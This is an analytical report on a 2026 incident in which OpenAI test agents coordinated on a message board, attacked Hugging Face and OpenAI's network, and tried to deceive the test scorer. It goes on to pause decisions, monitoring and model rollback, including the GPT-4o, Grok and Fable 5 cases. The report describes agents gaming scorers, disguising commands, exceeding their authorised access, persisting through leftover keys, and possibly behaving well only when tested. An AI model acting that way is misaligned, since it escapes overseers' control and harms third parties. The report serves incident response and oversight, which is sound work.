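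### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI invited METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy ones, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is the best evidence on how visible the problem was before agents reached Hugging Face.

About 1,200 agents used the main July message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within a few hours of the first message on the evening of 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. By 10 July, most messages were about deceiving the automated scorer. On the afternoon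 of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then using the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack in total.

This gave OpenAI about three days to notice its agents organising openly on its own server. Anyone reading the messages could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the attack, because hundreds of supposedly isolated agents were assigning work to one another. Many agents also wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. In one example OpenAI published, an agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and their reasoning would have been just as useful to a monitor.

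OpenAI had systems for monitoring such reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It says its newer system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible given how explicit the agents were. But OpenAI had improved its monitors at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a different incident.

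METR and Redwood also found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but the agents could already produce the expected answers. They believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained those answers legitimately. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

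The mistaken explanation did little damage in July, because responders could disconnect the agents without knowing why they sought the data. The mistake would matter more in deciding when to restart the tests. A company that believed its agents were looking for an answer key might move the key somewhere safer and resume testing, leaving the agents with the same incentive to attack the scorer.

The review also makes it less clear how the attack ended. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it, but METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that activity on the board fell sharply towards the end of 13 July. Hugging Face may therefore have been removing the last of a shrinking group of agents. The incident continued after the activity at Hugging Face ended, with agents attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

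METR acknowledges limits to these findings. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse the material. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised a command, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors used.

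METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement during editing. This gives little reason to doubt the counts of agents and messages. A larger problem is that the reviewers did not investigate the missed warning in May, the decision of 27 June or the restart, so nobody outside OpenAI has published an independent examination of the choices that mattered most.

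### Which decisions were wrong at the time?

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it said that they should have. Some of the company's decisions can fairly be defended as mistakes that were clear only in hindsight, but others can't, because staff already had several of the relevant facts.

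OpenAI's initial reliance on the isolated network looks wrong mainly in hindsight. OpenAI had tested the network, and the agents got through by finding flaws that nobody knew about. Few people in May would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to attack another company over a test score.

Letting the run continue on 27 June was a mistake, even given only what the staff knew then. They had established that agents were communicating when they should not have been and were using a shared server to reach other parts of the network, although they did not know about the administrator access. Both findings undermined the assumption that the test was isolated, which was the reason it was considered safe to run without the usual safeguards. Pausing an internal test would have delayed some research but would not have affected customers.

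Pausing the tests in June might not have prevented the intrusion. When the outage forced a pause in July, OpenAI repaired the server and restarted the tests two days later, and it could easily have done the same in June. To change the outcome, somebody would have had to keep the agents off the network until they found out why the agents were doing this.

That makes the restart on 7 July the more important decision, and it is harder to judge. The leaders responsible did not know about the message board. They had found a flaw, fixed it and informed the software's maker, so resuming looked reasonable to them. But OpenAI's on-call staff had identified the message board eight days before the outage investigation, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI had the information but failed to pass it on to the leaders. They also knew that agents had created an administrator account for themselves,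 which was a reason to examine the agents as well as the server.

The enquiry of 17 July was another missed chance to find the connection. Nobody could have expected OpenAI to know that it was the source, but it could have searched its network records for unexpected traffic to Hugging Face, or asked whether anything in the investigation pointed to OpenAI. Either step might have revealed the connection three days earlier and, more usefully, before agents read the 956 secrets on 19 July. Any developer that has recently caught its agents misbehaving should probably check for a connection to its own systems whenever another company reports an attack by unidentified agents.

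The delay on 19 July looks more like the result of poor preparation than of a bad decision. The alert concerned unusual use of credentials, and staff linked it to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests by type across the company, which implies that responders had no quick way to do so that Sunday. Under a rule OpenAI introduced later, staff are expected to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That rule would have called for a pause about two hours before the agents read the secrets, but somebody would have needed to know already which tests to stop.

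## How sure must the company be before it stops a model, and who decides?

Staff who receive an alert have to decide whether to stop the model before they know what the alert means. Waiting until they are certain lets a misbehaving model keep going, but stopping it at every alert means losing a lot of useful work to false alarms. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do, so the answer is different for an internal test and for a product with millions of users.

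### When is a pause worth its cost?

Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *H* the harm per hour if it is real and the model keeps running, and *C* the cost per hour of pausing. While the question is open, the company should pause if

*p* × *H* > *C*

which is the same as pausing whenever *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *H*. The dollar figures that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that pausing an internal test costs $5,000 an hour in idle chips and delayed research, and that escaped agents would do $500,000 of harm an hour, mostly to companies whose servers they enter. The threshold for pausing is then a 1% chance that the agents have escaped, so staff should pause even if they think the alert is 98% likely to be false.

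Suppose withdrawing a popular product costs $5 million an hour, counting both the company's lost sales and its customers' lost work, and the misbehaviour would do $10 million of harm an hour. The threshold is now 50%. Staff who are only 20% sure the misbehaviour is real should keep the product running while they investigate, unless they can take a milder measure, which they usually can. If switching off the model's access to tools costs $200,000 an hour and prevents nine tenths of the harm, it is worth doing once staff are just over 2% sure. Full withdrawal would then cost another $4.8 million an hour to prevent the last $1 million of harm, which is not worth it even if staff are certain the alert is real.

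Some pauses also have a one-off cost, such as the work lost when a test has to restart from the beginning. If that lost work cost $20,000 and the investigation took two hours, pausing the internal test would cost $30,000 in total to avoid up to $1 million of harm, and the threshold would rise to 3%. A test that can resume where it left off avoids this one-off cost, so a lower probability of harm is enough to justify pausing it.

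The developer bears the cost of a pause, but much of the harm from failing to pause falls on other people. If a company expected to bear only a tenth of that harm, and counted only that tenth, it would wait until it was 10% sure of a problem before stopping the model, instead of 1%. This is one reason to agree on thresholds in advance, preferably with someone who isn't responsible for the research schedule.

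### Irreversible harm and false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that harm builds up steadily and that money can repair it, but nobody can recall a copied model or a published list of passwords. One way to allow for such losses is to multiply the loss by the chance of it happening in a given hour and add the result to *H*. A one-in-1,000 chance per hour of a $1 billion loss adds $1 million to *H*. For the internal test, that triples *H* and lowers the threshold to a third of one per cent. For the product, a one-in-100 chance per hour of the same loss would add $10 million to *H* and halve the threshold to 25%.

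Nobody can reliably estimate the size of such a loss, and the result depends heavily on that estimate. But the company can lift a mistaken pause as soon as it learns of the mistake, and it cannot undo a leak. A fixed rule, such as pausing whenever an agent may have reached outside systems, is probably safer than asking an engineer to estimate probabilities at three in the morning. Anthropic acted this way on Thursday 23 July, when it began reviewing its old test transcripts, found some in which Claude "may have" reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day.

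False alarms lower *p*, often by more than people expect. Suppose the model misbehaves in one test run in 10,000, and a monitor always catches it but also flags 0.5% of normal runs. In 10,000 runs, the monitor would raise about 51 alerts, one of them real, so each alert would have about a 2% chance of being real. That is high enough to pause an internal test if the threshold is 1%, but far too low to justify withdrawing a product. If the monitor flagged 5% of normal runs instead, the chance would fall to about 0.2%, below that threshold, and staff would need to check each alert before pausing anything.

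Even a brief investigation can greatly change the estimated probability. By the time the 27 June responders gave their advice, they had found enough evidence to put it far above 2%.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI adopted a rule that makes pausing the default. The company's monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and anyone paged may end the experiment. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

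The new rule would require responders to justify letting a test continue, whereas in June they had to justify stopping it. This is consistent with the arithmetic for internal tests, because a team that still cannot rule out a breach after investigating for half an hour will rarely put the chance below 1%.

The test keeps running in the meantime, which is a weakness. Notification can take up to 30 minutes and the decision another 30, so agents could carry on for an hour after the monitor first flagged them. On the illustrative figures for the internal test, if the alert has a 2% chance of being real, letting the test run for the second half-hour does $5,000 of expected harm, while pausing it costs $2,500. For internal tests, it would make more sense to pause first and use the half-hour to decide whether to resume.

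The rule also applies only to activity that is monitored. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring is compulsory for tests with tools and for reinforcement learning with tools, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The requirement applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable of the two models in the July intrusion. It extends to all use with tools for Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. Monitoring runs every day, even when nothing goes wrong, and OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

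OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which it revised after the incident, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on the tests in July. OpenAI does not describe how it made the estimate or how many other alerts the same settings would have produced that week, so readers cannot tell whether the page would have stood out.

The estimate also covers only the time until staff are paged. A day is more than enough time to pause the tests under the 30-minute rule, but a faster alarm would have helped only if staff had also kept the tests paused until they understood the alarm.

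### Who may stop a model, and who may restart it?

OpenAI concedes in its plan of action that the behaviour of agents does not always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incidents. A security team investigating suspicious traffic mostly wants to know whether there is an intruder, so it can reasonably close the case if the traffic comes from the company's own test. A safety team that worries mainly about harm to users will find that an internal test has no users. The researchers running the test may see only an agent trying unusually hard. Each group can answer its own question correctly without anyone asking why the agents are cooperating.

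Separate procedures can make this worse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. Under the safety plan, staff assess whether an event qualifies as a safety incident, determine its severity and notify the appropriate teams. An event that doesn't seem to qualify may therefore never reach the people who would have understood it. Bringing in both teams before anyone has classified the incident would be safer, as OpenAI's new paging system does for the most serious alerts.

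Severity levels are meant to take some of this judgement away from whoever is on call. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level. It includes attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and defeating another company's security controls. Under this list, staff would have had to escalate the message board, because unauthorised coordination requires escalation even if they haven't found an intruder or a victim.

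OpenAI also promises to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, coordinate warnings to affected parties and approve a restart. Its report does not name the holders of those powers. A sensible division would follow from what a mistake costs in each case:

| Decision | Who should be able to make it | What a mistaken decision costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an internal test | Any responder on call, without asking | Some hours of research |
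| Isolate a shared system | The security lead on call | Delays for every team that uses it |
| Restrict or withdraw a product | A named executive or deputy, reachable at all hours | Lost service for customers |
| Warn an affected organisation | The person leading the response, with legal advice but no veto from the test's owners | A confusing or unnecessary warning |
| Restart | A senior person outside the team that ran the test, with findings from both security and alignment staff | A repeat of the incident |

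Restarting a model needs more authority than stopping it because whoever approves the restart assumes that the company has found the cause. In early July, OpenAI's leaders made that assumption without knowing about the message board. Letting anyone pause a test does little good if the test's owner can quietly restart it the next morning.

Both companies have since restarted work more carefully. OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, its largest planned run was still on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller runs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic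 paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and that some remained paused awaiting manual review or better monitoring.

Before restarting a model, a company can test for the behaviour that made it stop, as OpenAI did in an earlier case. The company had given staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI says it paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring. The new tests gave whoever approved the restart some evidence about the model itself, whereas the repairs in July gave evidence only about the server.

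### Emergency authority in the companies' frameworks

The main AI developers publish safety frameworks for handling severe risks. Most were written to help decide whether a model has become too capable to build or release without stronger safeguards, which is a slower decision than whether to stop a model in an emergency. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting development in eight and for halting deployment in nine. Its list of nine common elements does not include emergency response.

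Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions based on risk assessments and receives reports that the company is breaking the policy. The governance section contains no emergency stop procedure and does not name a deputy to act when the officer is unavailable. Elsewhere, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which does not commit it to doing so.

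Earlier versions of the policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, contained a firmer promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But that promise was about capability levels, so it would not have settled who could stop a test on a Sunday either. Anthropic says its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers how it responds to safety incidents. Anthropic's quick stop on 23 July also shows that a company can act fast without an emergency procedure in its main policy.

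At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decisions, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. That process suits a planned release better than an agent that is already on somebody else's server. The first version of the framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, made the group responsible for a fast-track process for emergencies and also provided for safety drills. The newer governance framework has response teams that contain incidents where necessary, but its section on incidents does not specify who may order a stop.

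Google DeepMind and Meta also tie their commitments to capabilities, in the versions METR reviewed in December 2025. Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards, and includes conditions for halting both development and deployment. Meta promises to stop development if it assesses that a model has reached its critical risk threshold and it cannot reduce the risk. Meta's commitment to stop is the plainest among the four companies, but it depends on a completed assessment, which responders do not have in the first hours of an incident.

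Of the four, OpenAI has published the most specific rule for an incident in progress, though only after an incident had occurred. Its 30-minute rule appears in a technical report and a blog post, and the company says it will revise its main framework to bring its new safeguards together. Until it does, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the rule is a lasting commitment or just current practice.

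Sometimes a government decides. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of the company's models. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. A company therefore needs to be able to withdraw a model quickly, even if it would never choose to do so itself.

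### The case against automatic stops

An automatic stop will sometimes be wrong, and if the model is in a product, the mistake will disrupt customers. A withdrawal can last weeks. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the June order. A false alarm should take much less time to resolve, but hospitals and software companies that had built the model into their work would notice even a few hours without it. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer's files may also leave them in a worse state than letting it finish. Anyone who learns what triggers the stop could also trigger it on purpose.

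These arguments are strong against automatically shutting down a whole product, but much weaker against stopping a single conversation or an internal test. OpenAI already blocks individual requests from business customers when its monitors detect misbehaviour. Its guide for those customers, *Misalignment monitoring*, tells them to stop further actions in the affected conversation, keep the records and not retry automatically. Other conversations can continue. The guide also warns that setting up an alert does not by itself stop anything.

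Alarm fatigue is harder to answer. People who see repeated false alerts start to dismiss them, and requiring a pause for each alert gives them a reason to do it faster. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor of internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts that needed human review. At the illustrative cost of $5,000 an hour, a half-hour pause for each would total $2.5 million. Under the internal test's 1% threshold, the pauses would be worth that money only if at least ten of the thousand alerts were real. Severity levels help because the company can send moderate alerts to a queue and require a pause only for the few that suggest a broken boundary.

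Developers may also have had too little monitoring to suffer from fatigue. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* quotes Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, complaining about both OpenAI and Anthropic that "They don't monitor what's happening." That was too sweeping, since OpenAI did receive an alert in June, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the tests that went wrong.

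Staff can learn to dismiss even rare alerts if they always have an innocent explanation, as they did for ExploitGym's traffic. A better trigger is something that should never happen in a properly isolated test, such as a connection to an outside address. OpenAI is also adding what it calls deception-based tripwires. A typical one is a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to use it is very likely to be a real problem. Because such alerts have so few innocent explanations, the company could pause a test automatically when one occurs and investigate afterwards.

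## How can a misbehaving model be restricted, rolled back or shut down?

A company can end an internal test by stopping some programs. It has more options with a product, because customers can often keep using most of it while staff deal with the part that misbehaves. O'Brien and colleagues sorted these options into five groups, from limits on particular users to full shutdown, and suggested combining them to suit the incident. The table follows roughly the same order and adds rollback and changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before every conversation. The times are rough and assume the company built the controls in advance.

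| Measure | How fast it works | What it leaves running | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Minutes, if the company knows who its users are | The model, for everyone else | Nothing for most, everything for those shut out |
| Limit the rate of requests | Minutes | Everything, more slowly | Delays, mainly for heavy users |
| Remove tools or forbid certain uses | Minutes for a tool, longer to enforce a ban | The model as a source of text | Automated work stops, conversation continues |
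| Change the system prompt | Hours | The same weights, with the same tendencies | Usually little |
| Add or tighten a filter | Hours for a simple one, weeks for one that needs training | The same weights behind the filter | Some harmless requests fail |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day for a very large product | The earlier version and any derived models | The update's improvements |
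| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | Internal copies and any that partners host | The whole service, unless there is a fallback |
| Lock away the weights | Days, mostly spent finding every copy | Copies that staff missed, and whatever the agents left behind | Nothing beyond the withdrawal, though researchers lose access |

### Limits on users, rates and tools

Blocking an account works against a person who misuses a model, but it does much less when the model itself misbehaves, since the model may misbehave for any user. Limiting access to approved customers is more useful, because it lets a customer such as a hospital keep its service during the investigation. But attackers could still get in through an approved account. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company cuts off even its approved customers because the attackers who had beaten its filters could probably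 break into those customers' accounts too.

A limit also has to cover every route to the model. In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce undressed images of women and children. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that by 9 January Grok was telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to make images, while the separate Grok app still made them for anyone. Charging for the feature only reduced the number of people who could misuse it. On 14 January, according to ForkLog, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

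Rate limits give responders more time to act. An agent held to a tenth of its normal speed needs ten hours to do an hour's damage, but it can still copy a password with a single command. Removing a misbehaving agent's tools is usually the best early step, because it needs them to do nearly all the harm it can do to other people's computers. Customers can still ask it questions. Removing tools does not help with a chatbot whose harm lies in what it writes.

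### Prompts and filters

A company can change a system prompt quickly because it is editing text, not weights. OpenAI found that its product's prompt and surrounding software could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a hundredfold cut applied proportionally to the number of agents, seven would have remained, and they could still have shared what they found. The prompt also helps only where the company supplies it, and researchers running the bare model or business customers who write their own instructions may not have it.

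Filters check requests or answers and block some of them. They too leave the tendency to misbehave in the weights, and they also block some harmless work. A filter may be an acceptable permanent solution for a fault the company understands well, but if the company doesn't yet understand the fault, the filter is better used as a stopgap while staff prepare something stronger.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025

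OpenAI used a prompt change in this way when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company considered this a safety concern, partly because so many people had begun asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

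OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and had released it to all users by Friday. It watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a 29 April post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users that day. The first users to get the update had it for about five days, with the revised prompt in place for the last day or two.

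OpenAI reversed the whole GPT‑4o update, including work on memory and fresher data, which nobody had complained about. Users lost little as a result. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, told them they were using an earlier version and that further fixes were coming. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Changing the prompt and the model within two days limited the harm but made it harder for outsiders to identify the cause. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. In an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the flattery to training. It said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial but together had weakened the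 main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. If OpenAI is right, the new prompt could only have masked the problem. A company can check whether the prompt or the model was the cause by running internal tests of each saved version of the model with each prompt.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little detail. This made the response harder, because customers who did not know the model had changed on 24 April had no reason to connect a strange answer on 26 April with an update.

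### Grok's abusive posts in July 2025

In July 2025, xAI's Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler in its public replies on X. Restoring an earlier model would not have helped because, according to xAI, the language model was not at fault. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had added obsolete instructions to the ones Grok normally received. One was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist users.

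Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and started investigating. At about 3:13 that afternoon, some 16 hours after the update, they switched Grok off on X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the bot appeared to stop its text replies first and its images later. xAI's other services kept running. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported the company's first statement within three hours of the shutdown. In it, xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it. The company apologised and gave a full explanation late on Friday 11 July.

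xAI seems to have spent several hours looking for the cause while the bot was still posting. It's hard to see what justified this. Nobody needed to know why Grok was praising Hitler to know that it should stop, and the company could have switched it on again in minutes.

Staff at xAI ran experiments with parts of the instructions removed and traced the behaviour to three lines. They then deleted the added instructions and restructured the system, and Gizmodo reports that they ran simulations to check whether the problem would recur. All of these details come from xAI's own account. On 9 July, Musk had said only that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which is consistent with the later explanation but doesn't mention the update.

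A company that keeps old versions of its model's weights, but not of its prompts and surrounding software, could roll back the weights when the problem lies in the prompts or software. Staff need to be able to restore the complete system as it stood on a given day and compare it with the current one.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic had to cut off all users to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic had released the two models, which share an underlying model, three days earlier. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

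Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reported at 11:18 pm Eastern time, less than six hours after the order arrived, that Anthropic had blocked the models. The company also had to block the copies that other companies offered to their customers. According to LBC, Amazon's cloud business said late that Friday that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". A shutdown plan therefore needs a contact, reachable outside business hours, at every partner that hosts the model.

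The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, including several less capable ones, and found they could do the same. In its statement that night, Anthropic argued that such a narrow weakness should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

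The administration's supporters described it differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, as saying that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. Anthropic's own test results support its position on the severity of the flaw, but they don't show what Amodei said. Either way, the company had to comply within hours with an order it thought was mistaken, with no time to argue first.

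Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which limited the disruption, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Partners using Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost access the same evening as any attacker who had been misusing Fable.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, with the large cloud services to follow. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests to Fable go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Harmless coding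 requests are now blocked more often too.

A filter with a fallback is far milder than withdrawing the model, but this one took about two weeks to produce, so it didn't help on the first evening. A list of vetted customers would have helped then. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company that has already checked who its important customers are can keep serving at least some of them under such an order.

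### Why an earlier version may have the same fault

Rollback helps only if the earlier version is better. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced, but its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while before the update. Restoring the old version therefore probably reduced the problem without eliminating it.

OpenAI's findings about the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion are more worrying. After the incident, OpenAI searched the model's recorded reasoning from training. Over one training run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed at a roughly constant rate, but the serious kind, such as passing on data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common, and training had sometimes rewarded them. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original,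 found a way to reach it, copied the answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. An earlier checkpoint from that run would probably have caused less serious trouble, but its agents would still have been communicating without authorisation.

The company also has to decide how far back to go. Suppose it has 64 checkpoints from a training run, and the fault persists once it appears. Staff can find the first faulty checkpoint in six rounds by testing the middle one and halving the range each time. If the fault grows gradually, as it seems to have done at OpenAI, there is no clear first faulty checkpoint, and the company has to choose how much of the fault to tolerate. Going back further also discards more useful training, possibly including later safety training.

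Developers often train a new model from an existing one, or train it to imitate an existing one's answers, and either method can pass on a fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing several versions at once when it is unclear whether an earlier one would be safe.

OpenAI went further in July 2026 and stopped a whole family of research models, along with the models derived from the one behind the intrusion. It moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the keys that protect the checkpoints. The company has not published evidence that the derived models behaved badly, so this looks like a precaution. It was sensible because the model behind the intrusion was a prototype with no customers, and the shutdown mainly disrupted research. The decision would be much harder for a company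 whose entire product line descended from one faulty model.

This kind of shutdown depends on a register that lists every checkpoint, the model it came from, where its copies are and what is using it. Staff should also compare the register with what is running on the company's machines, because a forgotten checkpoint, like the one OpenAI found on 29 July, is likely to be missing from the register.

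Even a complete list of a model's relatives can miss other models involved in an incident. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also used the message board and took part in the attack. OpenAI says the incident did not affect the availability of its products, so the company seems to have relied on the safeguards around the product rather than withdrawing Sol.

### Cleaning up what agents leave behind

The same incident can happen again even after a company completely replaces the model. On 19 July 2026, a different internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's server using keys and code that earlier agents had left there. The keys allowed agents to issue themselves new administrator credentials at any time, so they did not need to maintain a rogue account or a hidden program.

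Deleting rogue accounts achieves little while somebody still holds a key that can create more. It is safer to stop the agents, rebuild the machine, issue new keys on the clean machine, and only then remove the accounts and watch for new ones. CISA's guidance after the SolarWinds hack also put rebuilding machines before changing passwords.

OpenAI removed the footholds it knew about, wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines, and started rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Eventually it removed the software server from its research sandboxes. Rebuilding is slow and expensive, but it also removes footholds that cleaning would miss because nobody has found them.

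Some of what a misbehaving model leaves behind is text that other agents can read. The message board of May began when agents found another agent's notes and started adding their own. OpenAI attributes the July incident to a combination of messages from other agents, impossible tasks and very long working times. A replacement model with no particular tendency to break rules could still find such a note and act on it. The clean-up should therefore cover shared folders and any saved memory that agents can read, as well as accounts and keys.

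Records of misbehaviour can also end up in training data, so a company that shuts down one model might train another to misbehave in the same way. OpenAI plans stricter filtering of model-generated training data that could introduce or reinforce bad behaviour.

### What to show before switching a model back on

O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, with outside testers involved where possible. If no fix is good enough, they would retire the model. For less extreme misbehaviour, whoever approves the restart should be able to see evidence that:

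- staff can reproduce the misbehaviour in the stopped version, and the version they want to run does not show it under the same conditions
- they know the cause or, failing that, have a barrier that would hold if the behaviour came back
- they have accounted for every copy and derived model
- they have rebuilt the machines the agents controlled and replaced every key the agents could have reached
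- monitoring that would have caught the original incident is running, and somebody on duty can stop the model

A clean test means little unless the same test has already reproduced the fault. xAI set a good example by replaying the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's misbehaviour. Rare faults also require many test runs. If a fault appears in one run in 1,000, an unrepaired model has about a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without showing it. Staff would need about 3,000 clean runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

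The tests also have to be hard enough. OpenAI found that its agents became more likely to join the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and they spent longer reasoning, so a model could pass thousands of short, easy tests and still misbehave on harder tasks. O'Brien and colleagues add that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and no number of clean runs can rule this out. The barrier and the monitoring therefore have to work even if the model has not changed.

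A repair can introduce new faults, so the tests should also cover ordinary use. Restarting in stages after that, as OpenAI has done since July, limits the damage from a mistake. OpenAI also restricts the network access and prompts of the models it brings back, and it did not automatically allow even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests to resume.

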